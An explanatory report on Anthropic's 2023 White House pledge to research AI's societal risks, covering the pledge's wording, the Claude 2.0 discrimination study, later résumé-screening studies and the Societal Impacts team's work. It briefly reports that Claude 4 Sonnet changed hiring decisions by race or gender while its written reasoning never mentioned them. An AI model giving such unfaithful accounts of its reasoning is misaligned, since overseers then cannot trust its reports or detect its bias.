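# Anthropic and the July 2023 White House pledge to research AI's societal risks

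## What Anthropic promised in July 2023

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that can answer questions, draft documents and write code. The company launched Claude in March 2023 and presented it as an assistant that grew out of research into "helpful, honest, and harmless AI systems" (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, 2026). Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a form of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit.

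On 21 July 2023, four months after that launch, President Joe Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the company leaders who watched Biden speak in the Roosevelt Room (O'Brien and Miller, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, Associated Press, 2023). All seven companies accepted the same eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists in full under safety, security and trust.

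Under safety, the companies agreed to "red-team" their models (have people attack them to find failures) and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Under security, they agreed to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under trust, they agreed to help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to prioritize research on societal risks, and to develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

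The seventh promise on the list is about societal risks, which are harms that AI may do to groups or to society, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Much of the public discussion of AI safety has instead been about catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon.

Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and no one was assigned to check whether they kept them. In a second report from the same day, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the commitments involved third-party oversight, without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, made the same observation three days later in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023)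 and called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) considered it a key design flaw that nobody had arranged to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done.

The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" and wrote that managing AI's risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The pledge was meant as a stopgap until there was a law, so what Anthropic promised depends mostly on the pledge's wording.

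### The seventh commitment, part by part

In the title of the seventh commitment, the companies promise to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", "including" harmful bias, discrimination and the protection of privacy. These three are examples, so research on other societal harms would count too. Going by the title alone, a company keeps this promise by doing research.

The text under the title is two sentences long. In one, the companies "recognize the importance" of keeping AI systems from spreading harmful biases or discriminating. That wording does not commit them to any action. In the other, they commit "generally" to do five things: empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who set and enforce a company's rules against harmful uses of its product), advance research on AI safety, advance privacy, protect children, and actively manage AI's risks so that people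 can enjoy its benefits.

The title and the operative sentence match surprisingly poorly. The operative sentence omits the word "prioritize" and the title's first two subjects, bias and discrimination. It does mention research, but on AI safety, a field so broad that a company could work for years on, say, the risk of models escaping human control without studying discrimination. Privacy appears in both, as a research subject in the title and as something to "advance" by any means, not only research, in the operative sentence. Only the operative sentence mentions trust and safety teams and children.

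The White House also issued a fact sheet that day. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet's version of the seventh commitment starts out close to the title, but the White House added that AI's track record showed how insidious and widespread these dangers were, and that "the companies commit to rolling out AI that mitigates them". This is a promise about products, so research could help a company keep it but would not be enough if the model it sold continued to discriminate.

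The preamble to the official list uses even stronger language. In it, the White House described a duty to earn people's trust, which "means ensuring that the technology does not promote bias and discrimination". Ensuring this is a higher standard than mitigating harm, because a company can mitigate a harm by making it somewhat smaller. But the preamble is not part of the list of commitments, so it is probably best read as the administration's account of its aims.

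| Wording | What a company would do | Place of bias and discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Give priority to research on societal risks | Subjects to study |
| Operative sentence | Empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research and privacy, protect children, manage risks | No mention |
| Fact sheet | Do the research and release AI that mitigates the dangers | Harms to reduce in the product |
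| Preamble | Make sure the technology does not promote bias or discrimination | Harms to prevent |

These differences affect whether a company has kept the pledge. Suppose a developer publishes a careful study showing that its model treats job applicants differently by race, then releases its next model with the same fault. It has done what the title describes but failed by the fact sheet's standard. A developer that fixes the fault and publishes nothing does better by that standard, though an outsider could hardly tell that it had done any research. A developer that hires more child-safety staff but does nothing about bias has acted on the operative sentence and ignored the subjects in the title.

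The official list has a better claim to be the binding wording than the fact sheet, because the White House introduced the list as the commitments "that companies are making", while the fact sheet is the government's summary for the public. Within the list, a lawyer would probably look first to the sentence containing the word "commit". Wang and colleagues did roughly that when they scored the companies. They based their four tests for the seventh commitment on that sentence, and none of the four concerns research on bias or discrimination. Most readers and most press accounts have relied on the commitment's title instead.

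### What "prioritize" leaves open

Neither the companies nor the White House defined "prioritize" or specified what this research should take priority over. The comparison could be with research that makes models more capable, which would set a very high bar for a company whose business is selling capable models, or with research on catastrophic risks. It could also be only with the company's own earlier effort, in which case a lab that went from two researchers on bias to four would have kept its pledge.

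The companies also named no budget, number of staff, share of computing power or minimum number of studies, any of which would have given outsiders something to count. The commitments began "immediately", but the companies set no deadline for finishing any of the work.

It is unclear whether signatories had to change their behaviour. Soon after the announcement, *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines* described most of the commitments as relatively easy to fulfil and noted that some companies might be able to say they already fulfilled them. A company that had a research group on societal risks before July 2023 might have met the pledge by carrying on as usual. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggest a public report after six months, partly to show whether a company did anything it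 would not have done anyway.

The seventh commitment, unlike the sixth, contains no duty to report. The two are easy to confuse because both deal with bias. Under the sixth, companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model within scope. The report should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and the model's effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias". Developers now usually publish this material in a system card, a document released with a new model.

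If Anthropic released a covered model with a system card that left out bias, the omission would count against the sixth commitment, even if the company published a separate research paper on discrimination. A system card with thorough bias tests is some evidence of work on societal risks, but it does not show that the company prioritizes such research.

In the first commitment, the companies also agreed to give bias "significant attention" when red-teaming. They agreed to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the reports that the sixth commitment describes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, because the companies promised public disclosure only under the sixth commitment, a company may be keeping the others without having published any proof. If Anthropic published nothing about some piece of societal-risk research, outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had breached the seventh.

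### Scope and duration

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out this explicit focus on frontier models as a notable feature of the announcement.

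Claude 2 was one of the existing models against which later ones would be compared, so the sixth commitment did not require Anthropic to report on it. Anthropic would have to report only on a later model that was more powerful overall than everything on the market in July 2023. Nobody specified how to measure "overall more powerful", which would have made it hard to classify a model that was better at some tasks and worse at others.

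However, the limit does not seem to apply to the seventh commitment. It covers commitments that "mention particular models", and the seventh concerns the societal risks of "AI systems" in general. On this reading, research on Claude 2 or another company's model counts towards the pledge as much as research on a newer and stronger Claude.

Eight more companies signed a version with a different scope in September 2023. That version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compares a company's new models with the most advanced model that company has already produced, instead of with the whole industry's models as the July text did. The wording of the seventh commitment did not change. Anthropic signed in July, so it should be judged by the July text.

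The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues come into force". A law on a different AI risk would not meet that condition. In its July 2026 account, Anthropic describes a framework it uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and with other regulations. The framework deals with cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy are not on that list, so rules of this kind do not look like a replacement for the seventh commitment.

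The change of administration in January 2025 did not end the pledge either. When Donald Trump returned to office, he rescinded the executive order on AI that Biden had issued after the July announcement. But the July commitments were the companies' own promises rather than a presidential order, and Wang and colleagues note that they "were not undone".

The pledge disappeared from Anthropic's website in early 2025. After people noticed, co-founder Jack Clark said that this was not "a change in substance" and that Anthropic still followed the commitments (People of Color in Tech, 2025). By August 2025, they were fourth on Anthropic's public list of eight voluntary commitments. The same page connected Anthropic's research on discriminatory outputs with a G7 code of conduct and a business pledge from Seoul, but not with the White House commitment whose title mentions discrimination.

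### Three views of Anthropic's record

In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and cited research on discriminatory model outputs, the emotional impacts of AI and political even-handedness.

Other observers think the companies have kept the commitments only in part, or have not shown that they kept them. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, Merve Hickok saw "some good practices" that fell far short on governance and the protection of rights. Both judged the industry as a whole, whereas Wang and colleagues scored each company separately.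 They found enough public evidence to credit only Google and Inflection with empowering trust and safety teams.

Wang and colleagues also argue most fully that a pledge this vague can't be kept or broken. They call the seventh commitment the clearest example of loose wording on the list, ask what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or protecting children, and question whether commitments this general are meaningful.

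## The December 2023 study of discrimination in Claude's decisions

Anthropic's best evidence that it kept the pledge is a study it published on 6 December 2023, less than five months after the White House announcement. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 to decide thousands of hypothetical cases, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured how its answers changed with a person's age, gender and race. The study closely fits the pledge, whose title mentions discrimination.

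### An earlier experiment on course admissions

Anthropic had started this kind of research before the pledge. In February 2023, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, by Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, tested whether a language model becomes less biased when simply told to be.

In one of their three experiments, the researchers used a prompt in which a law professor asks the model whether to admit a student to a popular course. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, entrance exam score and college grades, which the researchers took from a survey of about 27,000 US law students in the 1990s. They then switched only the race, between Black and white, and compared the model's probability of answering "yes".

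With no special instruction, Ganguli and colleagues' largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When the researchers asked it to be fair and to reason about how to avoid discrimination before answering, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student than the white one. When asked only to be fair, the same model favoured white students by 15 points early in its training on human feedback and Black students by 10 points at the end. The researchers took no position on which outcome was better, because they thought that would depend on the context and on local law.

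This experiment covered one kind of decision and two racial groups. The December study extended the approach to 70 kinds of decision and three traits.

### How the researchers built the test

Tamkin and colleagues first had a language model propose 96 topics on which someone might ask an AI for a decision. After human review, 70 remained, including job offers, insurance claims, work visas and kidney transplants. For each topic, the model wrote a template, a paragraph about a case with blanks for the person's age, race and gender and a yes-or-no question at the end. The researchers intended "yes" to always be the good outcome for the person, so a higher chance of "yes" would mean better treatment.

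They then filled in the blanks with nine ages (20 to 100, in steps of ten), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five racial groups (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American). That made 135 versions of each template and 9,450 prompts in all. In a second version of the test, only the person's name hinted at their race and gender.

To check the templates' quality, the researchers collected 405 human ratings. In a memo for policymakers with the same title as the study, Anthropic (2023) cited the "high level of agreement" among these raters as evidence that its method produces realistic, high-quality scenarios. However, the raters saw only 29 of the 70 templates, and some of the others had serious faults.

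The researchers recorded the probability that Claude gave to "yes", which shows differences that a yes-or-no answer would hide. If Claude's probability of approving a loan rises from 60% to 70% when the applicant's race changes, its most likely answer is "yes" both times, but it has treated the two applicants differently.

### The discrimination score

The study's main measure is the discrimination score, which uses log odds. The odds of "yes" are the probability of "yes" (p) divided by the probability of "no" (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log odds of zero.

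The researchers analysed the answers with a mixed effects regression, which estimates the average effect of each trait while allowing for differences between scenarios. Their baseline was a white man aged 60, the midpoint of the age range. The discrimination score for a trait is the change in the log odds of "yes" when a person has that trait instead of the baseline one. A positive score means that the model favours people with the trait (positive discrimination), and a negative score that it disfavours them (negative discrimination).

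Suppose Claude has a 50% chance of approving the baseline man's application. For someone whose trait has a score of +1.0, the chance is 73%. With a score of +0.15, it is about 54%.

The same score represents a smaller change in probability when the answer is already close to certain. If the baseline man's chance is 90%, a score of +1.0 raises it only to 96%. The score is useful for comparing traits or models, but it doesn't directly show how many people would get a different decision.

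### What Claude 2.0 did

Without any intervention, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every non-white group over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. White men therefore fared worst on race and gender, the opposite of the pattern most people worry about and of what Ganguli and colleagues had found when they gave no instruction.

The effects of race were smaller when Claude received only names, but they were still statistically significant for every group except Black people. That exception is weak evidence of equal treatment, because human raters recognised only 58% of the Black names as Black, and Claude may have failed to recognise some too. The version with names is closer to real life, since a job or loan application is more likely to show a name than a racial label.

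A later version of *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, listed by the NeurIPS machine learning conference for 2024, reports both positive and negative discrimination in six Claude models. So Anthropic's researchers extended the work beyond one release and published results unflattering to the company's product.

### Changing the prompt

Tamkin and colleagues then tried several prompt-based interventions, which add text to a model's instructions to change its behaviour without retraining it. In some, they told Claude to make sure its answer was unbiased, and in others they asked it to explain its reasoning while avoiding stereotypes. According to the memo, the two that worked best were adding a statement that discrimination is illegal and telling the model to pretend the prompt had contained no demographic information.

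The best interventions cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15. The researchers also checked that Claude's decisions still depended on the facts of each case, because a model that said "yes" to everyone would score perfectly but be useless. Its decisions after the interventions had a correlation of about 92% with its original ones. This is reassuring, but a correlation can't detect a uniform shift towards more favourable answers.

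In the memo, Anthropic told policymakers that simple prompts can "nearly eliminate" discriminatory outputs and described these prompts as a "dial" for controlling discrimination. "Nearly" is fair for a single decision, but if the approval rate started at 50%, a score of 0.15 would still mean almost 40 extra approvals for every 1,000 equally qualified applicants in the favoured group.

A customer would also have to know about these prompts and add them. The study therefore does more to satisfy the commitment's title than to satisfy the fact sheet's promise about products.

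Anthropic released the dataset and prompts with the study, and other researchers have used them. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), for example, adapts the 70 templates to Dutch and English and expands them into 151,200 prompts for two OpenAI models. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) call the dataset the "canonical demonstration" that testing a model's decisions can reveal disparities that grading its written answers misses.

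### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

The cases were hypothetical and each was about a paragraph long, whereas a real employer or lender would supply a résumé, a credit file or a long conversation. The study covered age, race and gender but left out other traits, such as religion and disability. It also did not examine intersectional effects, where a combination of traits has an effect that the separate effects do not predict. If Claude had treated older Black women unusually badly, separate averages for age, race and gender might not have shown it.

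The study also didn't include a human decision-maker. A loan officer might ignore Claude's advice, or follow it only when it matched what they already thought, so the score could overstate or understate the effect on real applicants.

Anthropic also wrote that it does "not endorse or permit" the use of its models for high-risk automated decisions like these. Its sensible reason for studying them anyway was that other people were increasingly likely to use language models for such decisions and would need tools to measure the danger. But the study mostly tested uses that Anthropic forbids, so it provides little information about whether Claude discriminates in permitted tasks, such as tutoring or drafting letters.

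### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, June 2025) is the most direct challenge to the memo's optimism. Marks works at Anthropic, so the paper is only a partly independent check, and it is further evidence that people at the company study discrimination.

Karvonen and Marks had models screen real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed to signal race and gender. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which came from the December 2023 study. In a simple setting, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero, as Tamkin and colleagues would have predicted.

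The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, despite the same anti-bias instructions. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the researchers added the 10% rule. They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but removing it left them about the same size.

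An employer would have had trouble noticing any of this. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

They did find a more reliable fix, which they built using Anthropic's dataset. They identified patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, then held those patterns at a neutral midpoint while the model worked. In the four open models they tested, this usually kept gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. Anthropic could do this with Claude, but its customers can't because they have no access to the model's internals.

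Résumé studies from 2026 mostly agree on the direction of the bias, though the gaps are smaller:

- *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports on fourteen models, each tested on 24,024 paired job applications. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names, while newer models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points and mostly favoured women.
- *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models chose women and Black candidates more often than equally qualified men and white candidates. Some models, such as GPT-5, were more balanced.
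- Morla and colleagues tested four models on 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They found a small effect in hiring, where names that signalled white men scored lowest, and they warned against generalizing from it.

The pattern in Claude 2.0 therefore does not seem specific to one model or dataset. It also seems to have persisted across several generations of models, even though developers have known about it since at least 2023.

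### What the prompts do to individual decisions

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared a model's answers with those it gave when the prompt contained no race or gender, which the original study had not done. The answers given without that information are arguably a better standard than the original answers, which may already have been biased.

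They rewrote 65 of the 70 scenarios so that the versions of each one differed only in race, gender and the grammar that goes with them. Then they ran the scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from China. Three instructions similar to Anthropic's removed some of the average bias towards groups, although both models still favoured Black people under all three. But the instructions also moved individual answers further from those the models gave without knowing the person's race or gender. The table shows the average distance in log odds, where zero would mean that the answers were identical.

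| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The last instruction did worst, and it is close to one of the two that Anthropic's memo described as most effective. The two results are compatible because a prompt can make a model treat groups more alike on average while also making it say "yes" to people it would otherwise have turned down. Christian and Mazor did not test Claude, so it's unclear how far this applies to Anthropic's models. The method that worked in their experiment was giving the model an answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen the case without race or gender. The models mostly adopted that copy's answer, and no significant bias towards any group remained.

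### Faults in the dataset

Christian and Mazor rewrote the scenarios because they found many problems in the originals. They judged five of the 70 unusable. One of these was about blocking a caller's future calls and another was about permanently suspending an account, so in both "yes" was the bad outcome for the person. In a third, about a counsellor and a patient, the template assigned the gender to the counsellor and the race to the patient.

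A more widespread problem was that the wording changed along with the demographics. Christian and Mazor sorted the 9,450 prompts into sets whose prompts should have differed only by race, and found other differences in 91% of the sets. In a scenario about joining the military, for example, the prompts described 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men as "young" but white and Native American men of the same age as "not young". They also counted 1,386 spelling errors, which in certain scenarios were more common for some demographic groups than for others.

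The results on age are probably the least reliable. The dataset includes a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher and 100-year-olds who want to enlist in the military. A model that rejects a 100-year-old recruit is following the law, but the rejection would still be scored as discrimination.

These faults make the exact scores for Claude 2.0 hard to trust, but they probably don't explain the overall result on race, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen still favoured Black people when the wording was identical.

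Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raised a different doubt in *Compared to What?*. Language models often change their answers when someone rephrases a question, so some apparent reactions to race could be reactions to any change in the text. They ran the 70 original scenarios on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared the effect of each demographic change with that of a paraphrase that altered about as many words.

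On the larger Llama model, the raw effects resembled those for Claude 2.0. Being Black instead of white raised the log odds of "yes" by 1.00, being non-binary instead of male raised them by 0.70, and being 100 years old instead of 60 lowered them by 0.72. But none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases did, on either model.

Yang and colleagues say that this does not contradict the original result, since they tested a different model. Their comparison also measured the size of the changes in the answers, not their direction. Paraphrases that raise some answers and lower others can move them as much as a change of race that mostly raises them, but only the change of race would systematically favour one group. The original study had no paraphrase control, so it can't show how much of each score came from the trait itself.

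## What else Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has studied

The December 2023 study came from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, whose research programme began before the pledge and is still running. The team has since studied political opinions, jobs, emotional support and everyday uses of Claude, but has done much less on discrimination.

### A small team inside a fast-growing company

Deep Ganguli, formerly research director of Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, started the team alone when Anthropic was only a research lab, and he leads it today. Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023. With Alex Tamkin, who was first author on the discrimination study, the team had three members.

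By December 2025 the team had nine people, according to a profile by Field (2025), *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Anthropic then employed more than 2,000, so the team was less than half a percent of the staff. But Field also reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's other big competitors had no direct equivalent. The pledge doesn't specify whether to compare the team's size with the rest of Anthropic or with the rest of the industry.

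Most members told Field they had more ideas than time or staff. Most also wanted Anthropic to use their findings more to improve Claude itself, as the White House fact sheet promised. Ganguli said the company's leaders had always supported the team, including when it published what he calls "inconvenient truths". Still, Anthropic must approve the team's work, so outsiders would probably never learn of a finding the company held back.

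In March 2026 Anthropic merged the team into a new internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. The institute also took in the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, and a group of economists. It started with about 30 people, and Clark expected that number to double every year, as Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. Anthropic did not reserve computing power for the institute. Clark said the company allocates computing power weekly according to "what seems most important", except for what it uses to train its most advanced models.

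When Anthropic announced the institute, it said it wanted to answer questions about jobs, new threats, the values of AI systems and AI that improves itself, but did not list discrimination. It named three founding hires, two to work on economics and one on the rule of law.

The team has published steadily. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page showed 25 articles by the team, compared with 51 by the Alignment team and 38 by the Frontier Red Team. Article counts are a crude measure, since an article can be anything from a short note to a year's work, but these suggest that Anthropic gives real attention to societal risks and more to catastrophic ones.

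### Whose opinions, and whose rules

Durmus's first paper for the team, published in June 2023, was about whose opinions a language model reflects. She and her colleagues gave a model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in different countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. This is research on bias, as called for in the pledge's title, but it came out a month before the pledge.

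A second project, Collective Constitutional AI, also began before July 2023. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a written set of principles for how it should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to propose and debate rules for a chatbot. According to Field, Anthropic compared the result with its own constitution and made some changes.

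The researchers also trained a model on the public's rules. It showed less bias across nine social categories than a model they trained on Anthropic's rules. So this project also fits the pledge to research AI's societal risks, and it tested a remedy as well as measuring bias. But all the participants were American, so the project could do little about the national slant that Durmus had found.

### Clio and what people do with Claude

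Before Claude launched in March 2023, the team tested models in the lab and tried to guess how people would use them. After the launch, Claude had thousands and later millions of users, but the team couldn't see what they were doing without reading their chats. The team built a tool called Clio to solve this problem and described it in a 2024 paper. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

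Clio works in four steps:

1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as what task the user is working on.
2. The system groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or accounts.

Researchers see the descriptions and the counts, but never the conversations.

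Tamkin and Miles McCain, who built Clio, used it early on to check Anthropic's own defences. They worked with the staff who enforce Anthropic's rules and found people using Claude to write explicit sexual stories. They also found a network of bots using the free version to produce search-engine spam, which Anthropic's automatic filters had missed. The team published these failures, and Anthropic improved its detection of coordinated misuse. McCain told Field that Clio then became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". This seems to be good evidence that Anthropic acted on its pledge to empower trust and safety teams, because the researchers gave those teams a tool they use.

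Clio is poorly suited to studying discrimination, though, because it only analyzes conversations as they happened and can't vary a person's race as Tamkin and colleagues did. If Claude advises a manager to reject a job applicant, Clio can't show what Claude would have advised about the same applicant with a different name. It also can't show what the manager did next, a limit the team acknowledges.

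Anthropic launched the Anthropic Economic Index, the best-known product of Clio, in February 2025. The index sorts millions of anonymized conversations by the kind of work people are doing. The first report found that software work was the most common use. Anthropic had published six reports by July 2026, and the index now belongs to its Economics team. Lost jobs are a societal risk, so the index fits the pledge's title, but it is unrelated to bias, discrimination or privacy.

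Ganguli told Field in late 2025 that the team's research on the emotional side of Claude was relatively new and would be a priority for the following six months. The most urgent worry was "AI psychosis", a loose term for cases in which a chatbot draws a user into delusions.

That December, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person. The participants were all Claude users who chose to take part, so the results may not hold for the general public. This work fits best under the part of the pledge about managing AI's risks.

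Anthropic's spending on outside research also indicates its priorities. In June 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to a fund for research on AI's economic effects. It also set up a $5 million grant programme for independent research on users' wellbeing. Anthropic's July 2026 account of its commitments describes no similar fund for research on discrimination.

### Letting outsiders study the data

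In 2026 the team let three outside groups design their own studies and run them through Clio. They were a language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* gives the first results:

- The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.
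- The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show which side influenced the other.
- METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. They depend on Claude's own guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, although those guesses did correlate with real completion times in an earlier study.

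The Stanford result supports Tamkin and colleagues' expectation that people would use language models for high-stakes decisions. But the pilot left out business customers, who are most likely to use Claude to screen applicants or assess loans.

The partners in these studies could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. By contract, the company could review their write-ups only for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that would help people misuse Claude. But Anthropic chose three groups that it already knew and trusted. Its staff also checked every cluster before handing it over, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Most of what they held back described ways around Claude's safeguards. They also dropped one of the Oxford group's questions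 because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading results.

That kind of error is a general weakness of Clio. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one every time, however trivial. The instructions for describing clusters also bias the descriptions slightly toward harmful behaviour, so results can look worse than the conversations were. Because nobody can read the conversations to check, the partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people use AI more casually there, and some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on Claude's data.

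The pilot makes Anthropic's research on societal risks easier for outsiders to check, though it does not address any one part of the pledge. Anthropic released the same aggregate data to the public.

### Discrimination after 2023

Anthropic now reports its regular testing for social bias in its system cards. The main test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, an academic test that Anthropic has used since at least Claude 3 in March 2024. A typical BBQ question describes two people, say one old and one young, and asks which is bad with technology. In one version the text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other, the text contains the answer, and the model has to give it even when it goes against the stereotype.

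In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic spends about two pages on BBQ and about as many on political bias. The summaries at the front of the 2026 cards are less informative, because Anthropic reports on bias there together with other safety topics:

| Model | Anthropic's summary of a set of tests that includes bias |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Similar to earlier models |
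| Claude Opus 5 | Comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (also sold as Fable 5.1) | Mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5 |

The same tests cover users' wellbeing and Anthropic's rules on harmful use, so "mixed" could mean that bias got better, got worse or stayed the same. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that its system card still has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, which is where the bias tests appear in the Sonnet 5 card.

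BBQ tests for stereotypes in answers, so even a perfect score would not rule out the kind of unequal decisions that the 2023 study measured. A model could get every BBQ question right and still approve more loans for one group than for another. BBQ could easily miss a pattern like Claude 2.0's preference for women and non-white applicants.

None of the team's best-known later projects repeats the 2023 test on newer Claude models. The closest is probably the 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, which was only partly Anthropic's work. Tamkin had moved to the Alignment team by the end of 2025. Anthropic mentions wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, but not discrimination, in its current description of the Societal Impacts team.

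This gap is surprising because a repeat would take little work. Anthropic already has the 9,450 prompts, and after fixing their faults, it could run them on every new model and publish the scores in the system card. Anthropic has sustained its research on societal risks, but its work on discrimination in decisions looks more like one good project with an extension in 2024.

### Political even-handedness

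In November 2025 Anthropic published a test for political bias in Claude. The test pairs requests on the same topic, one from the left and one from the right, and a model scores well if it helps equally well with both. Anthropic has released the test for anyone to use.

Anthropic published this work at a time of heavy political pressure. In July 2025 President Trump had barred federal agencies from buying "woke AI". In October his AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic-led states such as California. Sacks was attacking the company's position on regulation, which included opposing a ban on state AI laws and backing California's SB 53. Dario Amodei responded with a long public statement, which said in part that several studies had found Anthropic's models were not "uniquely politically biased", as 404 Media reported in *Anthropic Promises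 Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

The team was interested in politics before the dispute with Sacks. It had been studying slanted opinions since 2023, and in late 2024 it helped Anthropic's safety staff examine how people might misuse Claude in elections. The timing of the research therefore doesn't show that the pressure produced it, though the pressure may have affected when Anthropic published it and how prominently.

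In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Anthropic reported that three of its newest models scored 99% on its even-handedness test. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) describes a small independent check by The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by machines. The site gave two of these models 36 pairs of mirror-image requests and had a non-Anthropic model or judge score the answers. Both models were even-handed on at least 34 pairs. This is mildly reassuring, but even 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of around 90%, and the site's test was designed differently from Anthropic's.

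Political slant is a kind of bias, so this research plausibly falls under the pledge's title. It can't replace research on discrimination, though, because a model could help Democrats and Republicans equally well and still treat job applicants differently by race.

### Privacy

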